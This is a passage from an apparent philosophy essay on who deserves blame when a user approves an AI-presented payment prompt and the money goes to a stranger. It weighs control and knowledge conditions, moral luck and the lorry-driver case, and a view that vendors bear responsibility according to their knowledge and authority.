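A rule can prevent harm efficiently and still blame someone unfairly. Moral blame usually requires control over an action and some knowledge of what it involves. Mo and colleagues describe a strict version of this requirement for intentional wrongs, in which the person must have chosen freely and actually known the relevant facts. The consumer who approved "Pay invoice 4471" chose to click but did not know the money would go to a stranger.

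Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person could easily have avoided it. Someone who never reads prompts may deserve criticism for that habit, even if reading this one would have revealed nothing. But another user may be just as careless and lose nothing because every invoice happens to be genuine, so blaming only the first user for the lost 8,000 makes blame depend on luck.

Some philosophers think outcomes matter even without fault. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that no bystander could share. The employee in variant C might reasonably feel something similar and want to warn the customers and apologise, but that does not mean the employee owes them 40,000.

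In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that the people and institutions behind an AI system should answer for its failures according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that test, the vendor keeps most of the responsibility when the user sees only a summary prompt, while a full prompt gives the user some of the knowledge and therefore some of the responsibility.
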